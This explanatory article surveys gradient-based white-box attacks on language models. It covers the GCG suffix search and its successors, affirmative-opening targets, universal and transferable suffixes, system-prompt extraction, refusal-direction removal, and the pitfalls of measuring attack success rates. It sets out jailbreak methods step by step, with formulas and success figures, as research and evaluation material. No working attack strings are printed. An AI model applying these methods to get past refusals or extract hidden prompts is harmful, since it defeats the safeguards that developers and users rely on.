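# Gradient-based jailbreaks and system-prompt extraction: what white-box attacks on language models have shown

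## Background: refusals, hidden prompts and access to the weights

A gradient-based attack on a language model is an automated search for text that makes the model produce an output the attacker has chosen. The search uses the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. Researchers have used these searches mainly for jailbreaks, which make a model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, and for system-prompt extraction, which makes a model reproduce its system prompt word for word. The system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places before the user's message and often wants to keep hidden. Most later attacks that add an optimised string to a prompt derive from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 search method.

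### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text (a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark) from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each entry in the vocabulary is as the next token. A program then picks one, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply y₁ … yₙ after a prompt x is therefore a product:

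P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on the tokens already written, so the opening of a reply strongly influences the rest. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLEAK*, designed an extraction attack partly around the model's resulting tendency to complete a text once its first tokens are in place.

Chat models work in the same way, although the screen shows separate messages. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, describes how a template joins the messages into one token sequence. Each message has a role (system, user or assistant), and control tokens mark where each begins. In the guide's example, the system message is an instruction to answer like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template puts the pirate instruction first,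 then the question, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that last marker, the model may go on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. The division into speakers is a convention the model learns in training, and two chat models built on the same base model can use quite different markers.

Some developers also train models to give some roles more authority than others when instructions conflict. OpenAI's documented format for its open gpt-oss models has five roles, from most to least authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. What most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message in this format. But the text for all five roles ends up in the same string of tokens, and the ranking holds only as far as training has made the model follow it.

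### What refusal training changes

Developers first train a model to predict the next token on a huge body of text, which gives a base model, and then fine-tune it by training it further on conversations. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make the model's behaviour safer, and refusal training is the part of it that teaches the model to decline certain requests. Refusal training changes the probabilities of tokens, so that after a request for weapon instructions, the tokens that open a refusal become very likely and the tokens that open an answer become very unlikely. An answer is still possible, because the standard way of computing the probabilities gives every token a value above zero.

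*Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an optimised prompt can make a model produce text it would otherwise be very unlikely to produce. The researchers deliberately chose a harmless target. They tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model that Meta had tuned extensively for safety, reply with a fixed series of random numbers. The model ordinarily opens with a phrase of agreement or refusal, and the paper reports the probability of the numbers as 0%. With an optimised string in the prompt, the model produced them every time. The 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The paper also cites a 2023 proof by Wolf and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring about any behaviour with a probability above zero, provided the prompt can be long enough. The proof shows that such a prompt exists but doesn't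 give a practical way to find it.

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it. Researchers have tested this by removing a refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output) along which refused and answered prompts differ. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, removed this direction from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave both models the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a widely used test set. Between 66% and 97% of the replies counted as successful attacks, depending on which automated judge assessed them. Removing a direction adds no knowledge to a model, so both models very probably already had the ability to write those replies. However, no person labelled the replies, and nobody checked whether the instructions in them would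 work. Both models are also small and several years old.

### Why a model can repeat its system prompt

The knowledge behind a refused answer is stored in the weights, whereas a system prompt is part of the token sequence. It comes before the user's message, and every token in the sequence can affect the probability of the next one. Users constantly need models to copy earlier text, for instance when they ask for a quotation from a document or a corrected paragraph. An extraction attack has to make the model apply this ordinary operation to the system prompt. Developers often add an instruction not to reveal the prompt, as Geiping and colleagues did in their tests to make extraction harder. That instruction is also text in the sequence, and it makes copying less probable, but no separate mechanism enforces it.

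Developers have commercial reasons to keep system prompts secret. Many products combine a carefully written system prompt with a general model run by another company, so anyone who has the prompt can clone the product. Hui and colleagues examined 7,165 applications on Poe, a platform that hosts such products, and found that developers had set the system prompt to confidential in 3,945 (55%). Some developers also have a security reason, because their prompts contain passwords or other credentials. OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, warns against this practice in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its list of risks, and advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret.

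### Gradients and three kinds of attacker

To search systematically for a string, an attacker needs a measure of progress, called a loss, that falls as the model's output gets closer to the desired one. The usual loss in these attacks is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen output. A probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about 6.9, one half gives about 0.7, and certainty gives zero. The gradient of the loss measures how much the loss would change if each number in the calculation changed slightly. Developers train a model by computing the gradient for the weights and adjusting them. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the input, which roughly indicates which tokens to swap to lower the loss.

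Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access, and a white-box attack uses the weights and gradients as well as the model's replies. An attacker with black-box access can only send messages and read the answers. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, covers the attacker's goals and capabilities as well as their knowledge of the model. All three affect how significant a successful attack string is.

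An attacker who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for download, has full white-box access but little use for an attack string on their own computer. They can remove the refusal direction instead, which succeeded far more often than a short run of GCG in tests by Wan and colleagues. They also have no system prompt to steal, because they wrote it themselves. An attack string becomes useful when a company offers the same open model as a service, because the attacker can optimise the string at home and then send it to the company's model. Geiping and colleagues give this as their reason for taking white-box attacks seriously, since many industrial platforms run open models.

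An attacker who can only query a closed model optimises the string on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target, and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it was not optimised on. In the extraction attack of Hui and colleagues, the attacker has neither the weights nor the hidden prompt, so they also optimise the string on shadow system prompts, which are sample prompts that stand in for the hidden one.

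Researchers who stress-test a defence have full access and usually the developer's permission. They design an attack against that particular defence (an adaptive attack) to find out whether any string gets through. One success shows a weakness, but a failure is harder to interpret because the search may have been too weak.

### How researchers count successes

The standard measure of jailbreaks is the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because studies usually count the share of harmful requests for which the attack was judged to have worked, rather than the share of attempts, and they differ in how many tries they allow per request. The rate depends on the judge, the set of requests and the number of tries, and changing any of them can affect it more than a real difference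 between two attacks does.

The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model. Wan and colleagues ran two attacks on two models, collected 520 replies for each pairing of attack and model, and applied eight automated judges to the same 2,080 replies. Some of their results, in per cent:

| Judge | GCG, Llama 2 | GCG, Llama 3 | Refusal direction removed, Llama 2 | Refusal direction removed, Llama 3 |
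|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2 | 5.0 | not labelled | not labelled |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7 | 6.3 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 | 66.2 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o with written yes/no criteria | 4.4 | 4.6 | 86.5 | 91.3 |

The GCG run used much less computation than the original method, so its low success rates don't show the most the attack can achieve. The more important result is how much the rates vary with the evaluator. Llama 2 is the weaker model by the HarmBench classifier's figures, Llama 3 is weaker by OpenAI Moderation's, and the human annotator found hardly any difference. Some of this variation comes from errors. OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs, and the HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and fake reviews. Some comes from how success is defined, since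 a list of refusal phrases counts an obvious joke as a success if the model did not decline to write it. The cutoff also affects the rate, which for the same scores from 1 to 5 was 4.6% when 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did. The human labels all come from the paper's first author, so they are better treated as a reference point than as ground truth.

Chouldechova and colleagues put the judge's errors into a formula. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

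TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But it misses more successes on the first model and counts more failures as successes on the second, so the measured rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

The number of tries can distort comparisons between attacks even more. Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a comparison published by Huang and colleagues, in which GCG had a success rate of 31% on Llama-2-13B-chat and a rival method had 89%. GCG got one reply per request, while the rival method drew 392 replies under varying settings and kept the most harmful. If a single reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7B-chat 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, 50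 times each under very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.

Some of those 160 requests, which come from an earlier study, don't clearly call for a refusal. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would break no sensible policy. Of the ten requests on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were fine. A test set like this produces high jailbreak success rates even on models that are behaving properly.

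Researchers can measure extraction without judging what counts as harmful, because they have the true system prompt and can compare it with the reply. The strictest measure, exact match, requires the reply to be the system prompt and nothing else. Substring match requires only that the whole prompt appear somewhere in the reply, so a reply that opens with a friendly sentence can still count. Hui and colleagues ignore punctuation in both, whereas *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a substring match only if the prompt appears unaltered. When Hui and colleagues tested an older set of handwritten queries on Llama 2 with role-play prompts, 48% succeeded by substring match but only 0.4% by exact match.

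*Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) also includes a looser measure, fuzzy match, which accepts a copy if its similarity to the original, measured by the number of edits between them, passes a set threshold. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), attacks on one version of the open model Vicuna recovered 42.5% of prompts exactly and 94.2% approximately. Geiping and colleagues use the term "attack success rate" differently, for the share of the text that overlaps with the target, averaged over 50 replies. A rate of 90% can therefore mean that nine prompts in ten were copied in full, or that nearly all of every prompt was copied. All these measures require the true prompt for comparison. An attacker who faces a real application does not have it and, as Hui and colleagues note, cannot tell from the reply alone whether the extraction has worked.

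## How gradients are used to search for an attack string

The search starts from a prompt with a few extra tokens, called the adversarial suffix, usually attached at the end. The attacker leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged and looks for the suffix that makes the chosen output most probable. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) framed this as an optimisation problem and introduced GCG to solve it.

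Let x be the prompt, s a suffix of m tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens, and y the chosen output. The usual loss for these attacks, called the token-forcing loss, is

L(s) = −log P(y | x, s)

and the task is to

minimise L(s) over all s in {1, …, V}ᵐ

Because the attacker fixes the output y in advance, computing this loss takes only one run of the model (a forward pass). The attacker appends y to the prompt, runs the model and reads the probability of every target token. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that without a fixed target, the attacker would have to let the model write its reply one token at a time and then compute the gradient through all of those passes.

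An attacker cannot try every possible suffix. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ suffixes of ten tokens, and each additional token multiplies that number by 32,000.

### Why text defeats ordinary gradient descent

Gradient descent lowers a loss by repeatedly changing every number in the input a little, in the direction the gradient indicates. This suits images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can't be changed slightly. An attacker with the weights can adjust a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, but the adjusted list generally matches no token, so nobody could type it into a chat window. Rounding it to the nearest real token often gives back the original token, or one with a quite different effect.

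Carlini and colleagues ran ordinary gradient descent on images, using open models that accept both images and text, and got the toxic output they had chosen in every case. The text optimisers of the time mostly failed. The comparison is imperfect, because an image gives the attacker far more numbers to adjust than thirty tokens do. But these models turn the image into embeddings and process them with the same kind of language model, which suggests that much of the difficulty with text lay in the search for a working string.

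The way round the problem is to use the gradient only to estimate which swaps are promising. A one-hot vector represents the token at position i. It has V entries, with a one for the token that is there and zeros everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector by a table to get the embedding, and the multiplication also works for fractions, so the loss has a gradient with respect to all V entries. Let gᵢ(v) be the gradient for token v at position i. If the position now holds token a, the estimated effect of replacing it with b is

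change in L ≈ gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate for attacks on text classifiers. One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, give an estimate for every possible swap at every position. With ten positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that covers about 320,000 swaps, each of which would otherwise need its own forward pass.

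### One iteration of GCG

GCG repeats five steps:

1. Run the model forward and backward on the current prompt and suffix to get gᵢ(v) for every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative gᵢ(v). The current token's own gradient is the same for every swap at that position, so it doesn't affect the order.
3. Make B copies of the current suffix. In each copy, pick one position at random and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
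4. Run the model forward on every copy to get its true loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again from there.

The method is greedy because it takes the best candidate at each iteration, and it works on coordinates because each candidate changes a single position. The published algorithm doesn't compare the best candidate with the suffix it replaces, so the loss can go up from one iteration to the next.

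Nearly all of the computation goes into the fourth step. A search of T iterations needs about T × B forward passes, or hundreds of thousands in typical published runs. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG on Llama-2-7B-chat took 8.9 seconds per iteration and about 76 minutes to search for one request, using an A100, a data-centre GPU.

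### A worked example

An invented example shows why GCG can't skip the fourth step. The prompt asks a model to name a fruit, and the attacker wants the reply "lemon". The suffix has two positions, and the attacker may fill each with one of four tokens: cup, blue, sour or tree. The search starts from "cup cup", with which the model gives "lemon" a probability of 5%, a loss of 3.00. There are six possible single swaps:

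| Swap | Predicted change in loss | Predicted loss | True loss | True probability of "lemon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1: blue | −0.4 | 2.6 | 2.81 | 6% |
| Position 1: sour | −1.8 | 1.2 | 2.30 | 10% |
| Position 1: tree | +0.5 | 3.5 | 3.22 | 4% |
| Position 2: blue | +0.2 | 3.2 | 3.51 | 3% |
| Position 2: sour | −0.9 | 2.1 | 0.92 | 40% |
| Position 2: tree | −2.4 | 0.6 | 3.91 | 2% |

An attacker who relied on the gradient alone would put "tree" in the second position, expecting a loss of 0.6, or a probability of about 55%. The probability would actually drop to 2%. The best swap is "sour" in the second position, which ranks only third by predicted loss.

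The predictions are poor because a gradient describes the loss only very close to the current suffix. It gives the effect of mixing a tiny amount of "tree" into the second position. A real swap replaces "cup" entirely with "tree", and the loss may not change linearly over that distance.

With a shortlist of two tokens per position, GCG can try "blue" or "sour" in the first position, or "sour" or "tree" in the second, which gives four candidates. If all four get into the batch, it measures their losses and keeps "cup sour". With a shortlist of one, its only candidates would have had losses of 2.30 and 3.91, and it would have missed the best swap.

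Greedy search can get stuck when a better string is two swaps away and either swap alone raises the loss. The search is now at "cup sour", with a loss of 0.92. Suppose that "blue tree" would give "lemon" a probability of 90% (a loss of 0.11) and "blue sour" would give it 25% (1.39). Changing "cup" to "blue" first raises the loss to 1.39, and changing "sour" to "tree" first raises it to 3.91. A method that keeps the best single swap each time may therefore never reach "blue tree".

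### One string for many prompts

A suffix optimised on one prompt may do nothing for another. To find a universal string, the attacker takes several training prompts x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾, each with its own target, and looks for one suffix that lowers the sum of their losses:

minimise L₁(s) + L₂(s) + … + L_N(s) over s

The iteration hardly changes, except that the program adds up the gradients from all the prompts to make the shortlists and adds up the true losses to choose the winner. Zou and colleagues first limit the size of each prompt's gradient so that no single prompt can dominate the shortlists. They also got better results by starting with one prompt and adding the next only when the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The program can also add up gradients and losses across several models. This is simplest when the models divide text into tokens in the same way, because the entries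 of their gradients then refer to the same tokens.

Each candidate now needs a forward pass for every prompt, so an iteration over twenty prompts takes about twenty times as much compute as an iteration over one. But if the resulting string also works on prompts outside the training set, the attacker can use it on new requests without searching again.

### From HotFlip to GCG

Almost every part of GCG comes from earlier work. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. To make it misclassify an article, their search raised the loss on the correct topic. Changing one letter of "mood" made the classifier label a story about the centenary of Soweto as science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence. To find combinations of changes, they used a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions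 at each step instead of one. This search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when they counted only high-confidence errors.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues averaged the loss over batches of inputs to find strings that worked on any input. They kept the HotFlip estimate but wrote it in terms of embeddings, so that the predicted change in loss is (e_b − e_a) · ∇L, where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the old and new tokens. They then computed the actual loss for the most promising candidates. Adding three words to the start of film reviews cut one sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also used this search to attack GPT-2, an early language model. AutoPrompt (2020) chose one position at a time, used the gradient to shortlist tokens for it, and then measured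 their actual effect.

Chat models seemed to withstand this kind of attack. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested whether two optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, could find thirty tokens that made a model produce one to three toxic tokens. ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2. On Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned to avoid toxic output, its success rate was at most 8%, and GBDA's was 1%. Part of the drop is due to the chat format, in which the marker that opens the assistant's turn separates the attacker's text from the reply. Earlier work on ARCA had let the attacker control the tokens right up to the output.

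These results left open whether Vicuna was robust or the optimisers were weak. Carlini and colleagues settled this by testing the optimisers on problems known to have a solution. They used brute force to find token sequences that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely next token, then had the optimisers look for any sequence with the same effect. ARCA solved 11% of these problems and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 31% and 10%. The tests covered only GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. But GPT-2 was the easiest of the models to attack, and the optimisers still failed on most problems known to have a solution, so their failure on a chat model doesn't show that no attack string exists. The researchers conjectured that a better optimiser would find one.

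GCG appeared the following month. Its only difference from AutoPrompt, which Zou and colleagues call seemingly minor, is that it spreads its candidates over all positions, while AutoPrompt chooses one position before testing any. In the fruit example, an AutoPrompt step that chose the first position could do no better than 10%. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of forward passes and 100 harmful strings that the model had to reproduce exactly. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded with 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt with 25%. On Llama-2-7B-chat, GCG succeeded with 57% and AutoPrompt with 3%. This comparison is good evidence about the search itself, because the budgets were equal and exact matches can be checked without a judge.

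Zou and colleagues ran the same test on two methods that use continuous relaxation, which replaces the choice between tokens with quantities that can change gradually. GBDA keeps a probability for every token at every position and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. PEZ adjusts a set of continuous embeddings and rounds them to real tokens each time it computes a gradient. Neither reproduced a single string on either model, although each ran sixteen searches at once and kept the best. This is probably because a good relaxed solution loses most of its effect when converted to actual tokens. A later method called Soft-GCG returns to continuous relaxation.

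### Several positions at once, momentum and better starting points

GCG had many variants by 2025, and Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) name about ten in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. Most still use the gradient to shortlist candidates and then test them exactly, but change other parts of the method. Some researchers have replaced the gradient with random search or had AI agents design the optimiser.

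MAGIC, the method of Li and colleagues, changes several positions in each candidate. It is based on the observation that, in 1,000 iterations of ordinary GCG, the winning swap usually replaced a token whose own gradient was positive. The HotFlip formula explains this, because the predicted change in loss is gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a), and a positive gᵢ(a) means that just removing the current token should lower the loss. GCG does not use this term when it chooses a position, so it spends many of its candidates on positions where there is little to gain. MAGIC considers only the J positions with a positive gradient and changes about √J of them at once. This makes a move like the one from "cup cup" to "blue tree" possible in a single step.

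Momentum methods mix the gradients of earlier iterations into the current one, so that the shortlists change less abruptly. Probe sampling makes the exact test cheaper, by letting a small draft model discard weak candidates before the target model sees them. Another variant, I-GCG, combines good single swaps into one candidate, and also uses a different target and a better starting suffix. Li and colleagues ran all of these on Llama-2-7B-chat with the same hardware and code, on 50 requests from AdvBench:

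| Method | Success rate | Iterations | Seconds per iteration | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 | 8.9 | 4,549 |
| GCG with MAGIC | 74% | 334 | 8.9 | 2,989 |
| Momentum | 56% | 503 | 8.9 | 4,512 |
| Momentum with MAGIC | 70% | 489 | 8.9 | 4,362 |
| Probe sampling | 60% | 429 | 3.4 | 1,463 |
| Probe sampling with MAGIC | 60% | 389 | 3.5 | 1,389 |
| I-GCG | 100% | 55 | 9.3 | 515 |
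| I-GCG with MAGIC | 100% | 23 | 9.4 | 217 |

MAGIC made plain GCG about 1.5 times as fast, entirely because it needed fewer iterations. It also raised the success rate from 54% to 74%, but that is only ten more requests out of 50, and MAGIC did not raise the rate when combined with probe sampling. Momentum alone made almost no difference, though the figures come from the developers of a competing method, who had little reason to tune momentum.

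The starting suffix mattered more than any change to the update. When Li and colleagues started plain GCG from a suffix prepared by the I-GCG procedure, which carries a string found on an easy request over to harder ones, iterations fell from 510 to 64 and the success rate rose to 68%. An attacker who has found a suffix that works on one request can therefore find the next much faster, so attacking a long list of requests takes less time per request than the 76 minutes needed for a search from scratch.

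Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, also looked for a better starting point. They tracked the loss of each target token during a GCG run and found that the first token was the main obstacle. Because GCG adds up the losses of all the target tokens, improvements on the easier ones can outweigh progress on the first. Their method, DeGCG, first searches for a suffix that produces only the first token, then continues with the whole target. On Llama-2-7B-chat, its success rate on the test requests was 39.0%, against 19.5% for GCG with the same total number of steps.

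### Breadth of search

The trap in the fruit example suggests two more remedies. The search can sometimes accept a suffix that isn't the best available, or it can work on several suffixes at once.

Tan and colleagues tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse suffix. Their method, T-GCG, draws the next suffix from the candidates with probability proportional to exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is how far a candidate's loss exceeds the lowest in the batch and the temperature T controls how random the choice is. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, the success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when judged by a list of refusal phrases, but the difference was within the margin of error when judged by GPT-4o. More randomness made the results worse under both judges. Tan and colleagues call the results preliminary, and so far the results give little reason to prefer annealing.

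Tan and colleagues also ran ordinary GCG with a fairly small budget on three models of different sizes. As judged by GPT-4o, attacks on AdvBench requests succeeded 62.6% of the time on a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on one with a billion, and 4.0% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They think that larger models are harder to search. That may be right, but the three models come from different developers and had different safety training, so the test can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

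Following several suffixes at once has produced larger gains. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) divides the budget of a single long run among many short ones that differ only in their random choices. Its method, BOSS, scores the suffix at the end of each short run, continues from the most promising few, and picks the final string from all the suffixes it has collected.

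The scoring addresses a fault in the summed loss for universal strings. A request that the suffix already breaks still has a loss above zero, so the search can go on lowering the total there while it neglects the requests that still fail. BOSS therefore adds a second measure, the average loss over only the hardest requests:

L_hard(s) = (1/|H|) × Σ Lⱼ(s), summed over the requests j in H

where H is the set of requests with the highest losses under suffix s. It also favours suffixes that bring the loss below a threshold on as many requests as possible.

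Xiao and colleagues optimised one string on 20 requests with Llama-2-7B-chat and tested it on 200 requests from HarmBench, another standard test set. Over three runs, the average success rate was 43.7% for GCG and 78.7% for GCG with BOSS. Using the new scoring only to decide which runs to continue gave 55.0%, and using it only to choose the final string gave 65.2%. Much of the gain therefore comes from choosing a better string from those the search has already found. BOSS also raised the success rates of two other GCG variants on this model, from 29.8% to 66.8% and from 64.3% to 82.7%.

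The reported search time fell from 471 to 195 minutes on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. This is harder to accept than the success rates, because both versions make the same total number of updates, and dividing them among short runs shouldn't make each one faster. The paper attributes the saving to the staged structure of the search, but that doesn't explain a reduction of more than half. The preprint also seems unfinished, since the caption to its results for a second model describes the standard deviations as placeholders still to be filled in.

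The 78.7% is also not directly comparable with the 74% for MAGIC. Li and colleagues searched for a new suffix for each of their 50 requests. Xiao and colleagues had a harder task because they used one string for 200 requests, most of which were not part of the search. But their prompts also told the model in plain words to begin with the target text, which made the task easier. Both figures are for Llama-2-7B-chat, which was three years old when BOSS appeared.

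## Jailbreaks as the target: the objective and the success rates on open models

To use the search for a jailbreak, an attacker must choose which output to force. Zou and colleagues rejected the full harmful answer as a target for two reasons. Most requests have many possible answers, and the one the attacker writes down may be far less likely than others the model would give. A fixed answer also fits only one request, so it can't be the target for a universal string.

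### An opening that agrees

The standard target is only the opening of the reply, a short phrase in which the model agrees and restates the request. For a harmless request such as a poem about rain, it would be a sentence announcing a poem about rain. The attacker puts this opening in the place of y in the token-forcing loss. The probability of getting the opening followed by a harmful answer is then

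P(opening, answer | x, s) = P(opening | x, s) × P(answer | x, s, opening)

The search raises only the first factor. The attack also needs the second to be high, meaning that the model must be likely to answer once it has agreed. It often is, because instructions in ordinary writing tend to follow a sentence that announces them. Zou and colleagues describe the model as switching into a "mode" in which it produces the harmful content straight after the opening.

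The target phrase restates the request to keep the suffix from changing the subject. In earlier attacks that used images, forcing only the first token was often enough. In text, a suffix could make an agreeable first word likely by instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke. This would lower the loss without getting the model to fulfill the request. Later methods have changed the objective. IRIS also suppresses refusal, and *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) replaces the target phrase with a loss based on the refusal direction.

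### The first results, from 2023

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench to test GCG. For the jailbreak tests they ran 500 steps on Vicuna-7B and on Llama-2-7B-chat, and counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, which sometimes took human judgement. They searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, and then for one universal suffix on 25 requests, which they tried on 100 new ones. The success rates, in per cent:

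| Model and method | Separate suffixes | Universal, 25 training requests | Universal, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, AutoPrompt | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, GCG | 56 | 88 | 84 |

AutoPrompt's results on Vicuna show that forcing an opening is much easier than forcing a complete text. It got the model to reproduce only 25% of the harmful strings exactly, but to comply with 95% of the requests. Vicuna is so easy to jailbreak that the two methods have similar success rates on it, and the difference between them only becomes clear on Llama 2.

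Surprisingly, one suffix optimised for many requests worked better on Llama 2 than suffixes optimised for one request each. Searching over several requests at once may favour suffixes that weaken refusal in general over those that only fit one target phrase. But the 84% was measured with a single suffix, and another run could have produced a better or worse one.

### Why the lowest loss can pick the wrong string

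GCG keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) plotted the loss of every candidate during a search on Llama-2-7B-chat and found that some low-loss suffixes failed, while many with a higher loss worked. When low-loss suffixes failed, the loss on the first token was much higher than on the later ones.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the target opening has 20 tokens. With suffix A, the model gives the first token a probability of 5% and each of the other 19 a probability of 99%. The loss is 3.00 + 19 × 0.01, or about 3.2. With suffix B, every token has a probability of 80%, and the loss is 20 × 0.22, or about 4.5. GCG would choose A because its loss is lower. But with A, the model will almost certainly start with some other word, probably the first word of a refusal. The 99% figures apply only when the earlier target tokens are in place. With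 B, the model will write the whole opening if it always outputs the most probable token.

Liao and Sun kept every candidate suffix that GCG had tested and tried them all. This raised the success rate on 30 AdvBench requests from 20% to 77% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 93% to 100% for Vicuna-7B. On Llama 2, each request for which the attack succeeded had more than 12,000 working suffixes on average. They counted a success only if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals and Beaver-Cost, a model that scores harmfulness, flagged the reply as harmful.

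This compares one try per request with a huge number of tries, and more tries raise any success rate. The program always chose the most probable token, so each suffix always got the same reply and lucky sampling can't explain the difference. Judging errors are a bigger worry, since a judge that reads thousands of replies to one request has thousands of chances to be wrong. But occasional errors wouldn't produce 12,000 successes per request, so GCG very probably discards many strings that work.

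Liao and Sun then used the working suffixes to train AmpleGCG, a language model that reads a request and writes suffixes for it. They tested it on 100 requests, including 56 chosen because the earlier search had failed on them. AmpleGCG jailbroke Llama-2-7B-chat on 83% of the requests with 50 suffixes per request, and on 99% with 200. On average, only 11 of the 200 suffixes worked, so the 99% rate depends on the attacker being able to try many suffixes and recognise when one succeeds.

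Most of AmpleGCG's improvement over GCG came from trying more strings on each request. The final string of a universal GCG run worked on 39% of the same requests. When Liao and Sun tried 257 strings saved during that run, at least one worked on 94% of the requests, compared with 99% for 257 strings from AmpleGCG. AmpleGCG's main advantage is speed. It took six minutes to attack all 100 requests with 200 suffixes each, while separate GCG searches took 122 hours. The six minutes don't include the searches that produced AmpleGCG's training data.

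### Agreement without an answer

A low loss on every target token doesn't settle the second factor in the formula, because the model may write the whole opening and then refuse, or continue with something vague and useless. Checking replies against a list of refusal phrases can't detect a useless answer, and it detects a late refusal only if the reply is long enough to include it. This may explain why *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that the maximum number of tokens in a reply could change success rates based on such lists by up to 30%. Earlier studies had not agreed on a length.

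Model-based judges can make the same mistake. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, noticed that Beaver-Cost often counted replies as successes when they neither refused nor gave harmful content. They used the stricter HarmBench classifier to remove nearly 1.6 million doubtful examples, then trained an improved generator on about 100 times as many successful suffixes as the original AmpleGCG had. On Llama-2-7B-chat, with 100 suffixes per request, the original scored 93% with Beaver-Cost alone and 81% when both judges had to agree. AmpleGCG-Plus scored 96% and 90%.

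About one in eight of the requests that counted as broken by AmpleGCG no longer counted once a second judge had to agree. The comparison between the generators is less certain, because Kumar and colleagues had used that second judge, the HarmBench classifier, to select the training data for AmpleGCG-Plus, so it favours their method. Mazeika and colleagues warn against scoring an attack with a measure its developers optimised it for. The same problem affects the original AmpleGCG, whose training data had to pass Beaver-Cost.

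A test by Cakar and colleagues shows that a high success rate from a list of refusal phrases is not, on its own, evidence of a jailbreak. They ran 200 steps of GCG on Llama-2-7B-chat to find one universal suffix and scored the replies in three ways. The list of phrases gave a success rate of 76%, while the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, both gave 0%. The list gave 39% even with no suffix, probably because the model refused in words that were not on it. The classifiers could recognise harmful replies, since they flagged 62% and 54% respectively when the researchers removed the refusal direction instead of adding a suffix. The suffix had changed how the model replied without making it do what the requests asked. The test used one suffix from a short search, so it doesn't show that GCG fails on Llama 2.

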